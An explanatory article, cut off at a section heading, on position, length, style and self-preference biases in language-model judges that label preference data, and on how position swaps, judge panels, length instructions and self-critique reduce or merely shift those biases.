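# Debiasing procedures for language-model judges that label preference data

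## How language models label preference data and where bias enters

A language model first learns to predict text, then goes through further training that makes its answers more useful. Much of that further training uses preference data. Each preference pair in the data contains two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. People supplied these labels at first, but many developers now use a language model, called a judge, instead. The labels a judge produces for training are called AI feedback.

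Much of the appeal of labelling with a language model is its low cost. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that it costs less than a tenth as much as labelling by people. Human evaluators liked the summaries and helpful dialogue from models trained on these labels about as much as those from a model trained on human labels. But a judge's choice depends on the order of the responses, their length, their formatting and which model wrote them, as well as on their quality. Newer judges still have this problem. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve bias tests on judges including GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5. The median 2026 judge changed about 10 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would produce, slightly more than the older GPT-4o.

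### From prompt to training label

A single pair of responses can illustrate the whole labeling process. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) asked Vicuna-7B, a small open model, for a travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii and collected 100 versions. One version opens with the writer's memories of the trip. Another opens by calling Hawaii a tropical paradise, then describes its islands and their cultures. Together, these two posts form an unlabeled pair.

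The next step is the judge prompt, a template with slots for the user's request and the two responses. Its wording follows *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues. It asks the judge to be impartial, to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail, to explain its choice briefly, and to end with A or B for the better response, or C for a tie. The judge, GPT-4, praised both posts and chose B, saying it was more detailed and covered a wider range of experiences. This may be a fair assessment or a preference for the longer text, and we can't tell which from the verdict alone.

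Some templates force a choice between two options. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes others that distinguish a tie between two good responses from a tie between two bad ones. Instead of asking for a letter, Lee and colleagues used the probabilities that the judge assigned to "1" and "2" as its next token, which give a soft label such as 0.6 to 0.4. They averaged the results from both orders, so a response that gets 0.8 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second has a final label of 0.6.

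Training then uses the label in one of two main ways. The older method first trains a reward model, a separate network that gives any response a numerical score r. The reward model learns from the labelled pairs by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly.

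The other route is direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). Each update makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to a reference copy of the starting model. The updates are larger when the model still ranks the pair wrongly.

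Both routes use only the judge's choice, not its reasons. Random mistakes partly cancel over thousands of pairs, but a consistent bias accumulates. If the judge tends to pick the longer post, a reward model can lower its loss by giving longer posts higher scores, and direct preference optimisation will shift probability towards longer text without producing an intermediate score that a developer could inspect.

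### Five biases

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a response because it comes first or because it comes last. Saito and colleagues express the ideal for an unbiased judge as P(a, b) = 1 − P(b, a), where P(a, b) is the probability that the judge prefers a when a comes first. GPT-4 failed to meet this ideal when Zheng and colleagues showed it two lists of tips on business etiquette in Japan, because it called whichever list came first the more detailed one. The reversal rate is the share of pairs for which the judge picks a different winner when the order is swapped.

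Length bias is a preference for longer (or shorter) responses that the quality of the content does not justify. Longer answers are sometimes more complete, so Zheng and colleagues tested for the bias by lengthening existing answers without adding information. In one case, the original answer listed the two processes in the central dogma of molecular biology, and the padded version listed each of them twice in different words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version, while GPT-4 detected the repetition.

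Style bias is a preference for one format over another when the content is the same. For example, a judge with this bias will favour an explanation with headings, bullet points and bold type over the same explanation in plain paragraphs. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses a harsher test in which the wrong answer has typeset equations and step headers while the correct answer is plain text, so a judge swayed by format picks the wrong answer.

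The last two biases concern authorship. A judge shows self-preference when it favours its own responses more than their quality justifies, as when GPT-4 compares its own summary with an equally good one by Claude and picks its own well over half the time. Family preference is the same bias towards responses from other models in the judge's series or by its developer, as when a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge overrates text from Gemini 2.5 Pro. These biases are hard to separate from real differences in quality, since a strong judge may simply write better responses. Zheng and colleagues saw some judges favour their own answers more than people did, but declined to call it a bias because they had little data and could not easily rewrite a response in another model's style while holding its quality fixed.

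### The main remedies

In a position swap, the judge compares each pair of responses twice, with the order reversed the second time. Developers then either declare a tie when the two verdicts conflict, as Zheng and colleagues did, or average the two results. The practice is also common outside benchmarks, and *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports its wide use in producing preference data.

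A panel combines the votes or scores of several judges, usually from different model families, in the hope that their biases differ. Judges that make the same mistakes add little information to one another, so a panel's real size is its number of effective votes, meaning the number of independent judges that would provide as much information. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that choosing judges from different families does not by itself make them independent.

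In reference-guided grading, the judge compares both responses with a reference answer. This method suits questions with a definite solution better than open-ended writing such as travel posts.

A length instruction is a line in the judge's prompt telling it to ignore length or to penalise unnecessary length. The default template of Zheng and colleagues includes one, but it also lists depth and level of detail as qualities to reward. Longer responses tend to have more of both, so the two instructions conflict.

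Developers can correct a judge's labels by having people label a sample of the same pairs. They estimate the judge's errors from the differences between the two sets of labels, then use that estimate to adjust the judge's labels on the remaining pairs, or the statistics computed from those labels.

### Who wrote the two responses

The effect of the two authorship biases depends on which models wrote the responses being compared. Saito and colleagues point out that self-preference matters a good deal when a judge ranks competing models, but much less in AI feedback, where in their account both responses always come from the same model. If a judge's score for a response is the response's quality plus a bonus for familiar authorship, two responses from the same model get the same bonus, and it cancels out in the comparison. This holds even if the judge wrote both responses.

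A judge's bias towards its own model's responses can favour just one response in a pair, because the two may come from different models. Lee and colleagues describe pairs whose responses come from "one or more models". If one of those models is the judge's own, its responses win more often than they should, and training pulls the new model towards the judge's way of writing. Mixed pairs also make the biases harder to tell apart. Models differ in how long their responses are and how heavily they format them, so a judge biased towards bullet points will appear to favour whichever model uses the most.

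Same-model pairs may not be wholly safe either. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that the scores of five reward models rise or fall weakly with how typical a text is of particular language models. Two responses from one model can differ in typicality, so if judges behave the same way, the bonus would not cancel exactly. This is an extrapolation, since the study tested reward models on text from many sources. Position, length and style bias still apply in full to same-model pairs. The Hawaii posts, for example, had a single author and were part of an experiment on length.

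### The signed bias score

To compare remedies, researchers need a number that shows both the size of a bias and its direction. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, uses a signed bias score:

b = P(judge picks the response with the feature) − P(judge picks the other response)

The score b runs from −1 to +1, and zero means no lean. Suppose a judge compares 50 pairs, each made of a short answer and a padded version with no new facts. If it picks the longer version 30 times, the shorter one 12 times, and declares 8 ties, then b = 30/50 − 12/50 = +0.36. If the developer then adds a length instruction and the counts become 14 longer, 26 shorter and 10 ties, then b = 14/50 − 26/50 = −0.24. The judge now favors shorter answers, though less strongly than it favored longer ones before.

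The score is meaningful only if the pairs are fair, so Soumik built pairs on which the right verdict is a tie. The position pairs put the same response in both slots, the length pairs compare an answer with an expanded version of it, and the style pairs show the same content with and without formatting. In the first set of style pairs, the formatted version was always in the first slot, which mixed style bias with position bias, so Soumik later added mirrored copies to separate them. A second set of length pairs compares a full answer with a cut-down version of it. The longer response is better in these pairs, so they reveal whether a judge simply penalizes length. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) takes a related precaution when it tests other biases, keeping only pairs in which the rejected response is at most twice as long as the chosen one.

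Where no such constructed pairs exist, human labels can be used instead. Saito and colleagues take the rate at which the judge disagrees with people when they preferred the shorter response, and subtract the rate at which it disagrees when they preferred the longer one. A positive result means the judge favours longer responses more than people do. People in their data also favoured longer responses, so a judge could score zero and still share the human bias.

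A judge with a position score of zero can also be affected by the order of the responses. If swapping the responses changes its choice on 30 pairs in 100, and it picks whichever response is shown first in 15 of them and whichever is shown last in the other 15, its position score is zero but its reversal rate is 30%. Any account of position bias should include both figures.

### Reducing a bias or moving it

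A debiasing procedure reduces a bias if the signed bias score moves towards zero, no other bias grows, and the remaining labels agree with an outside standard, such as human labels or known correct answers, at least as well as before. The procedure only moves the bias if the score changes sign, if another feature starts to bias the labels instead, or if doubtful labels merely become ties.

In practice, trying to remove a bias can reverse it. Fein and colleagues tested recent reward models whose makers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers. Several of these models penalised length so strongly that they ranked short wrong answers above long correct ones.

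The second condition guards against reward bias substitution, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a small language model with a penalty on length. Its responses got shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. They also prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can distinguish a true repair from a substitution or an overcorrection, so someone has to examine what the model produces after training on the repaired signal. None of the 30 published mitigation works they surveyed reports enough evidence to certify success. Judge labels alone can therefore show that a remedy failed, but they can only provisionally show that one worked.

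The outside standard is necessary because some of a judge's biases cannot be detected from its verdicts alone. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) examines length bias. If a quality value for every response and a single length-bias term are estimated from the verdicts, the verdicts fit equally well whether long responses are better or the judge overrates them. Collecting more verdicts does not help. The researchers could measure the length term only when they used a terse and a wordy version of the same content and required both to share one quality value.

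The swap-and-tie rule needs the same check, because it turns any verdict that depends only on the order of the responses into a tie. This brings the position score to zero whether or not the labels have improved. The rule can only remove wrong labels, not correct them, and it removes right ones too, so any gain depends on whether the removed labels were worse than the rest. On test pairs with one clearly better response, Soumik found that swapping lowered agreement with the correct labels, because many of the verdicts that became ties had been right.

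## What the mathematics of swapping and voting guarantees

A simple model of a judge's choice shows why swapping positions can bring the position score to zero and still leave the labels biased. The model uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of a choice. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, +1 means about 73%, and −1 means about 27%. Separate influences on a choice add up on this scale.

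### Quality, taste and position

Suppose a judge compares responses X and Y. Let q be how much better X is than Y, let t be the judge's taste for X over Y because of length, style or model family, and let s be the pull of the first slot. Then:

log-odds of choosing X = q + t + s, when X comes first

log-odds of choosing X = q + t − s, when X comes second

Both q and t are negative when Y has the advantage, and s is negative for a judge that favours the second response. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula of this kind, with separate terms for position, length and family.

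*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* added wordy, empty clauses to some answers, independently of how many correct statements those answers contained. The fitted effect of the extra words was +1.78 for Llama-3.1-8B, +1.45 for Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B and +1.32 for Gemini-2.5-flash-lite. The position terms for the same judges were +0.35, +1.08 and −1.30. Given two equally attractive answers, Qwen would choose the first about 75% of the time, and Gemini would choose the second about 79% of the time. For newer judges, *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates a position term of −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

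Averaging the log-odds from the two orders removes position:

½[(q + t + s) + (q + t − s)] = q + t

Taste remains after the swap because it depends on the response, not the slot. The first-slot advantage s cancels within each pair, so it may vary from pair to pair, but it must be equal for the two responses in a pair. If the first slot helps a long response more than a short one, half of the difference stays in the average and acts as extra taste.

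Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, prove the same result for longer lists of options, provided that every option takes every slot once. Their tests show that the mathematical model is only an approximation. On two classification tasks with 20 options, reversing the list changed about 33% of answers before averaging, and 14% and 18% afterwards. On a task with two options, the rate fell from 18% to zero, which was guaranteed because the average covered both possible orders. Accuracy on that task did not reliably improve.

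Many developers average the probabilities instead, as Lee and colleagues did. The two methods give similar results for the earlier example of 0.8 and 0.4 (0.60 and 0.62). For 0.99 and 0.40, however, averaging the probabilities gives 0.70 and the other method gives 0.89. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *DIAL* that under this model both methods always pick the same winner, but averaging probabilities pulls the label towards one half whenever the judge has both a position bias and a preference between the responses.

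Liu and colleagues calculate the size of this pull for nearly equal responses. If D is how often the judge picks the first of two equally good responses minus how often it picks the second, averaging probabilities multiplies the judge's log-odds by about 1 − D². A judge that picks the first response 90% of the time has D = 0.8, so only about 36% of its preference remains. The effects of quality and of the judge's taste shrink by the same factor, so the label becomes weaker but no less biased towards length. Averaged labels also fit reward-model training less well, because the loss assumes that each label's log-odds equal the difference between two scores. Cai and colleagues prove that averaged probabilities generally break this assumption once the judge has compared three responses with one another, though the mismatch is slight when s is small.

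A developer can also estimate the position bias s without judging any pair twice. Suppose the judge sees A before B in one comparison, B before C in another, and C before A in a third. The log-odds for the first-placed response sum to 3s, because each response's quality and taste terms are added once and subtracted once. Since taste cancels too, this method cannot measure it, and verdicts alone are not enough to separate taste from quality.

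### When the judge returns only a verdict

Many pipelines keep only the judge's choice of A or B. Suppose a judge has no random error and picks X whenever the log-odds for X are above zero. If q + t is larger in magnitude than s, the judge picks the same response in both orders. If it is smaller, the judge picks the same slot twice, and the swap rule records a tie. A pair therefore survives when the combined effect of quality and taste is larger than the effect of position, even if that combined effect comes mostly from taste.

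The following invented pairs all have s = 1:

| Pair | q | t | Log-odds, X first | Log-odds, X second | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. X slightly worse, much longer | −0.3 | +1.6 | +2.3 | +0.3 | X wins twice: kept, wrong label |
| 2. X better, same length | +0.8 | 0 | +1.8 | −0.2 | Verdict reverses: dropped |
| 3. X better and longer | +0.8 | +0.6 | +2.4 | +0.4 | X wins twice: kept, right label |
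| 4. X better but shorter | +0.8 | −0.6 | +1.2 | −0.8 | Verdict reverses: dropped |

Dropping the ties keeps pair 1, where the judge chose the longer but worse response, and discards pair 2, where the difference in quality would have led to the correct label. Pairs 3 and 4 have the same gap in quality, but only the pair whose better response is also longer is kept. X was the better response in three of the four original pairs. In the two that remain, the longer response wins both times and the better one wins only once. Averaging the log-odds would have labelled pairs 2, 3 and 4 correctly, but not pair 1.

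### Three rules for handling order

A developer can show each pair once in a random order, judge it in both orders and drop it if the verdict reverses, or judge it in both orders and average the results. We can compare these rules on a large hypothetical set of pairs in which q and t are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The judge has s = 1, makes no random errors, and has a taste only for length. The longer response is better in half of these pairs, so a fair judge would choose it half the time.

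| Rule | Calls per pair | Pairs kept | Better response wins | Longer response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, one call | 1 | 100% | 68% | 68% |
| Swap and drop | 2 | 48% | 88% | 88% |
| Swap and average log-odds | 2 | 100% | 75% | 75% |

Quality and taste agree in half the pairs, and those labels are all correct. In the other half, the stronger of the two determines the label, and quality is stronger half the time, so 75% of labels are correct overall. Showing each pair once gives the same verdict as swap and drop on the 48% of pairs that survive the swap, where 88% of verdicts are correct. On the rest it is right half the time, so its accuracy is 0.48 × 0.88 + 0.52 × 0.50, or 68%.

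Dropping reversals produces the labels that are most accurate and most biased towards length. The two columns match exactly because quality and the taste for length have equal weight here. If the taste for length were weaker, quality would gain more, but filtering would still raise both. The signed length score for swap and drop is +0.36 with ties included, the same as for random order, but +0.76 in the pairs that go on to training.

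Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) saw a similar rise in family preference in *Who Judges Matters*. Across all pairs, with reversals counted as ties, judges gave responses from their own family 6.7 percentage points more support than other responses. On the pairs with consistent verdicts, the difference was 21.1 points. They do not treat the larger figure as a corrected estimate, because selecting consistent pairs also changed the mix of judges and comparisons.

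*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* notes that judging both orders doubles the cost. In the invented set, 1,000 calls produce 1,000 labels that are 68% right, about 240 that are 88% right, or 500 that are 75% right. Random order works better than its accuracy suggests, because its extra mistakes favour neither response and partly cancel out. Liu and colleagues show that a label from one random order has the same expected value as the average of the two orders' probabilities. Across a whole dataset, randomising the order is therefore enough to stop position bias from pushing labels in one direction, and the second call mainly reduces noise.

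None of the rules can help much if s is close to zero, and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found no position bias in the 2026 language-model judges it tested. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the benefit similarly depended on the strength of position bias in a different task, where judges chose a score from a list of descriptions. Balancing the order of the descriptions detectably improved agreement with people in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset. Those 8 involved the judges with the strongest position bias.

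### Random errors and the 50% bound

Real judges can also give different answers to the same prompt. Awuni and colleagues work out how many reversals such noise could cause alone. Suppose a judge has a fixed favourite in a pair and picks it with probability p each time, whatever the order. A reversal happens when it picks the favourite once and the other response once:

reversal rate = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p) = ½ − 2(p − ½)²

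The squared term cannot be negative, so the rate never exceeds one half. If p varies between pairs, the overall rate is an average of numbers no larger than one half, so the bound still holds.

For a judge that ignores content and picks the first slot with probability f, a reversal means choosing the same slot twice:

reversal rate = f² + (1 − f)² = ½ + 2(f − ½)²

This is never below one half, so a measured rate clearly above 50% is evidence of position bias. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports forced-choice rates from 24% to 53% across judges. Awuni and colleagues measured 78.8% for Gemma, which fits f ≈ 0.88.

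A judge that reverses on fewer than 50% of pairs may still have position bias. With s = 0.5, the error-free judge in the invented set would reverse on 28% of pairs, all because of position.

Swapping can improve labels even when there is no position bias. A judge that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, gives the same verdict in both orders on 68% of pairs and is right on 94% of those. Asking twice in the same order would give the same gain, because it comes from repetition rather than from position debiasing.

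Repeating a comparison in the same order also lets us measure noise separately from position bias. *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the judge has an underlying verdict and flips it at random with probability e. If a is the judge's observed accuracy in one order, its accuracy without noise is (a − e)/(1 − 2e). Suppose e is 10%, and the judge agrees with people on 74% of pairs when their preferred response comes first and on 58% when it comes second. The corrected figures are 80% and 60%, so the gap between the two orders is 20 points without noise, compared with the 16 observed.

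### Majority votes and effective votes

Adding judges is another way to reduce random error. The classic argument for this is the jury theorem Condorcet published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it, the theorem assumes that each voter is right with the same probability p, greater than one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1, because the share of correct votes settles near p, which is above one half. With p = 0.7, the majority is right 78% of the time with three judges and 90% with nine.

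Judges can violate independence without seeing one another's votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that common causes, such as shared evidence or a shared way of looking at the question, lead voters to make the same mistakes. Language-model judges read the same two responses, and their training may have overlapped.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures the loss with a formula from survey statistics, named after Leslie Kish. Let k be the number of judges and φ the mean correlation between their errors, where an error counts as 1 and a correct vote as 0. If each vote has variance v, the average of k votes has variance (v/k)(1 + (k − 1)φ), while the average of n independent votes has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes:

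n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with φ = 0 provide nine effective votes. With φ = 0.2, they provide 9/2.6, or about 3.5. Doubling the panel to 18 raises this only to 4.1, and adding more judges cannot raise it above 1/φ, which is 5. Kohli's panel of nine had a mean correlation of about 0.39, which reduced it to 2.2 effective votes.

The formula assumes that all pairs of judges are equally correlated, and it describes the variance of an average vote, so a panel with 3.5 effective votes is not necessarily as accurate as 3.5 independent judges. The result also depends on the reference labels used to define errors. If the people who wrote those labels prefer long answers as much as the judges do, a vote for the longer answer counts as correct, and φ does not capture the shared preference.

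### A taste that every judge shares

To see what voting does to taste, split it into a part t that all the judges share and a part uⱼ that belongs to judge j alone. With position already averaged out, the mean log-odds of k judges are:

q + t + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ)/k

If the individual parts of the judges' biases are independent and centred on zero, their average shrinks as the panel grows. For example, if one judge in nine adds 0.9 for responses from its own family and the other eight are neutral, this family preference raises the panel's mean by only 0.1. The shared part t stays the same size at any panel size k. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Llama, Qwen and Gemini all favoured wordy answers, and averaging their three length terms still gives about +1.5.

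Hard votes lead to the same result. If the judges' individual tastes are independent and as likely to favour X as Y, most judges in a large panel choose X whenever q + t is above zero. The majority's accuracy on the invented set of pairs would therefore level off at 75% as the panel grows.

In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) prove a similar limit for human juries. In one of their examples, the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. More jurors can reduce mistakes in reading that evidence, but they cannot make it less misleading. As jurors are added, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence points to the truth, which is usually below 1. A long, polished but worse response is similarly misleading evidence for a panel of judges that all favor longer responses.

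When a shared taste makes each judge more likely to be wrong than right on a pair, the jury theorem implies that adding judges makes the majority less accurate. If the shared taste lowers each judge's chance of being right to 40%, and the judges are otherwise independent, a majority vote of nine judges is right only 27% of the time.

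## Experiments on length and formatting, and instructions to ignore them

Position swaps and larger panels don't remove a judge's preference for long or heavily formatted answers, so developers have to measure and treat it separately. The usual experiment changes one feature of an answer, such as its length, while keeping the content the same, and shows a judge both versions. A judge without this bias should return a tie or pick each version about equally often, so any surplus of verdicts for one version measures the feature's effect. It is hard to change only that feature, because lengthening an answer usually adds some detail and headings can make a text easier to use.

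### Padding an answer

In an early version of this test in 2023, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained numbered lists, asked GPT-4 to rephrase each list without adding information, and placed the new list in front of the old one, so that five items became ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two. The judges always rated two identical answers as a tie, so the padding accounts for the errors.

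That paper's default template includes the instruction "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." The list test compared judges, not prompts, so we can't tell what effect this instruction had. If the judges were given it, it didn't stop two of the three from failing the test.

Repetition is an obvious flaw, so GPT-4's good result may not extend to padding that reads well. Soumik used subtler padding. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer and an elaborated version with no new facts for each of 50 questions, ten each from mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual knowledge and instruction following. The short answers averaged 64 words and the elaborated ones 178. These 50 pairs are part of a set of 375 that also covers position, formatting and authorship. Five judges assessed the pairs between April and June 2025, and all five are now well behind the leading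 models.

The signed length scores were +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Llama's score means that it picked the longer answer 22 more times than the shorter one. Claude picked the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one, which could easily be chance. Soumik concludes that length bias depends on the model family, although only Google's family had more than one model in the test. A safer conclusion is that developers have to measure the bias of the particular judge they use.

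Soumik's cut-down pairs test whether a low score reflects a general bias against long text. The 25 full answers averaged 485 words, and each cut-down version kept about 40% of the answer, ending with a complete sentence. The five judges chose the full answer in 88% to 100% of pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 chose it every time, so its slight preference for shorter text on the padded pairs does not reflect a general bias against length. The control is less informative about Llama and the two Gemini models, because a preference for either length or completeness would favor the full answer. It is also an easy test, since a text that stops partway through is easy to spot.

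### Plain text and markdown

In each of Soumik's style pairs, one version is plain prose and the other uses markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold type. Averaged over both orders, the style scores were +0.76 for Gemini Pro, +0.72 for Gemini Flash, +0.68 for Claude, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Formatting swayed every judge except Llama more than padding did.

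The preference for markdown depended strongly on the subject. Gemini Pro and Claude picked the markdown version every time on mathematics questions, but on creative writing Claude had no overall preference and Gemini Pro scored only +0.25. GPT-4o's overall score is low because its preferences on different subjects offset each other, ranging from +0.40 on factual questions to −0.45 on creative writing. A correction based on the overall score would barely change either preference. These figures are rough because each subject has only ten questions.

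Judges might be right to prefer formatting somewhat if it helps readers. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each looked at 30 of the style pairs, in random order, and chose the version they would rather read and use. They picked markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini Pro picked it 97% of the time, Gemini Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. The two people agreed on only 53% of pairs, about as often as expected by chance, which suggests that the difference hardly mattered to them.

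This check is small, and one of the two people had designed the experiment. But its margin of error, about 13 percentage points either way, is too small to explain the Gemini results. If readers really do prefer markdown 57% of the time, their own style score is +0.14, so a developer who aims for a score of zero would get a judge that slightly underrates formatting.

### Asking for reasoning first

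One procedure Soumik tested makes the judge write a step-by-step analysis before its verdict. This lowered the style score of Gemini Pro from 0.76 to 0.60 and that of Claude from 0.68 to 0.49. A combined procedure that adds a scoring rubric and a position swap was less effective for these two judges, with scores of 0.74 for Gemini Pro and 0.73 for Claude. Llama scored 0.35 with the combined procedure, slightly below its starting point.

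The length scores mostly rose:

| Judge | Plain prompt | Reasoning first | Reasoning, rubric and swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

GPT-4o had almost no length bias under the plain prompt, which already asks for some reasoning, but it favoured longer answers when it had to analyse both answers step by step before giving a verdict. Soumik suggests that the more elaborate prompts make the longer answer look more thorough. That seems plausible, because a judge that has to list an answer's strengths will find more to list in a longer one, and the rubric awards points for completeness and depth of reasoning. No procedure lowered length bias for all five judges, although the combined procedure raised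 agreement with human labels for four of them, and the increase was statistically significant for three. None of the procedures that Soumik describes tells the judge to ignore length.

### Agreement with people, split by length

Padded pairs show how a judge treats filler, but most pairs in a preference dataset differ in content as well as length. Saito and colleagues studied such pairs. They started with three writing prompts (the Hawaii post, an email to a professor about a paper, and a blog post comparing smartphones) and had GPT-4 compare answers of different lengths in both orders. When the lengths were far apart, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer. At smaller differences, its preference for the longer answer grew smoothly with the difference for the Hawaii post and the email, but was erratic for the smartphone post.

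The longer answers may have been better, so the researchers compared the models' choices with people's in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations in which people marked the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 disagreed with people 33 percentage points more often when they preferred the shorter response than when they preferred the longer one. For GPT-3.5 the difference was 43 points.

Some of that gap could appear even if GPT-4 chose between responses the same way people do. Suppose people choose the longer response in 60% of pairs, and any two people disagree on 30% of pairs. In half of those disagreements, or 15% of all pairs, the first person chose the shorter response and the second chose the longer. Those are 37.5% of the pairs on which the first person chose the shorter response. The other half are 25% of the pairs on which the first person chose the longer one. The second person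 would therefore show a gap of 12.5 points without being biased relative to the first. GPT-4's gap is much larger, but zero is too strict a target when the people who supply the labels disagree with each other.

Saito and colleagues also caution that their measure records only which response is longer, so a difference of three words counts as much as a difference of three hundred. They recommend plotting agreement against the size of the difference. They also cite a summarisation study by Huang and colleagues (2023) in which GPT-4 preferred shorter texts when it scored them one at a time for faithfulness and coverage. So the direction of the bias can change with the task and the form of the question, even for the same judge.

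### Testing the instruction itself

A direct test of an instruction to ignore length compares the same judge on the same pairs, with and without the instruction. Two studies include this test, but together they cover only four judges, all on school mathematics. This is weak evidence for relying on the instruction when labelling open-ended responses.

In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025), Yang, Bao and colleagues built 500 pairs of responses. In each pair, the correct response was just a number, about two tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the wrong response was a worked solution of about 139 tokens. The accuracy of eight judges ranged from 20% to 76%, and all eight did better when the correct response also showed its working. When the researchers told one of the judges, Llama-3.1-70B, to avoid the bias, its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 57.6%, or seven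 more correct verdicts in 500.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself*, from October 2026, used the same length pairs to test newer judges. Its warning defines length bias, says that more steps do not make an answer more correct, and instructs the judge not to penalise a short answer. The paper also used a similar warning about formatting, with mathematics pairs in which the wrong answer has the professional layout. The table gives the share of correct verdicts, including results for a self-critique procedure in which the judge reviews its first verdict for bias and then decides again.

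| Judge | Length pairs: plain prompt | Warning | Self-critique | Formatting pairs: plain prompt | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% |

The length warning helped one judge and hurt two, each by about a point or less. The formatting warning made all three slightly worse. Differences this small may well be due to chance, but they do not support the paper's general conclusion that warnings consistently help.

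The judges could act on other warnings. When the wrong answers contained invented citations, a warning about false authority raised Gemma's accuracy from 51.0% to 74.8%, and the other two judges gained about 12 points each. Perhaps a citation is easier to disregard than length, because a judge that ignores an invented citation can still check the claim against facts learned in training. On the mathematics pairs, ignoring the working leaves the judge with only two numbers, and it must solve the problem itself to choose between them.

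The results may also depend on the wording of the instructions. Wei and colleagues, who define a judge as the combination of a model and a prompt template, found that the template significantly affects the judge's performance. Neither test of length instructions used the harsher kind, in which the judge is told to penalise unnecessary length.

An instruction to ignore length can conflict with other criteria in the template. The default template of Zheng and colleagues includes this instruction but also lists detail as a criterion. Their template for mathematics avoids the conflict by keeping the instruction and listing only correctness and helpfulness as criteria. Their template for scoring a single answer lists depth and detail and has no instruction about length.

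### Self-critique

Self-critique did better than a warning in all six comparisons. The judge first gives a verdict. A second prompt defines one bias, asks whether it influenced that verdict, and tells the judge to answer yes only if there is clear evidence. The judge then receives this analysis and makes its final choice. Gemma's errors on the 500 length pairs fell from 118 to 42.

Critiques improved accuracy on the length pairs more when the prompt named the bias. When *The Judge Can Debias Itself* asked Claude Opus 4.6 to critique its judgments for any systematic bias, without saying which, accuracy was 94.8%, compared with 94.0% for the plain prompt. It reached 97.8% when the prompt defined seven biases and 98.6% when it defined only length bias. Simply having the judge review its judgments therefore explains little of the gain on length. On formatting, the two less specific critiques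 both scored 97.4%, no better than the plain prompt.

The short response is correct in every length pair, so a judge that always chose the shorter text would score 100%. The test therefore can't distinguish a judge that has stopped overrating length from one that has started to underrate it. The formatting pairs have the same problem, because the plain answer is always correct.

Yang and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained models to detect biased verdicts. A detector trained only on yes-or-no labels did well on their original test, but its accuracy fell to zero on a reversed set in which the longer answer was always correct. A detector also trained to write out its reasoning stayed accurate on both. This is encouraging for self-critique, which also uses written reasoning, but *The Judge Can Debias Itself* includes no reversed pairs.

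The October 2026 study also used a version of the reasoning detector as an outside critic. All three judges became more accurate on the length pairs but less accurate on the formatting pairs. The detector had been trained on length but not formatting, so developers can't assume that a critic trained on one bias will help with the other.

### One penalty for five judges

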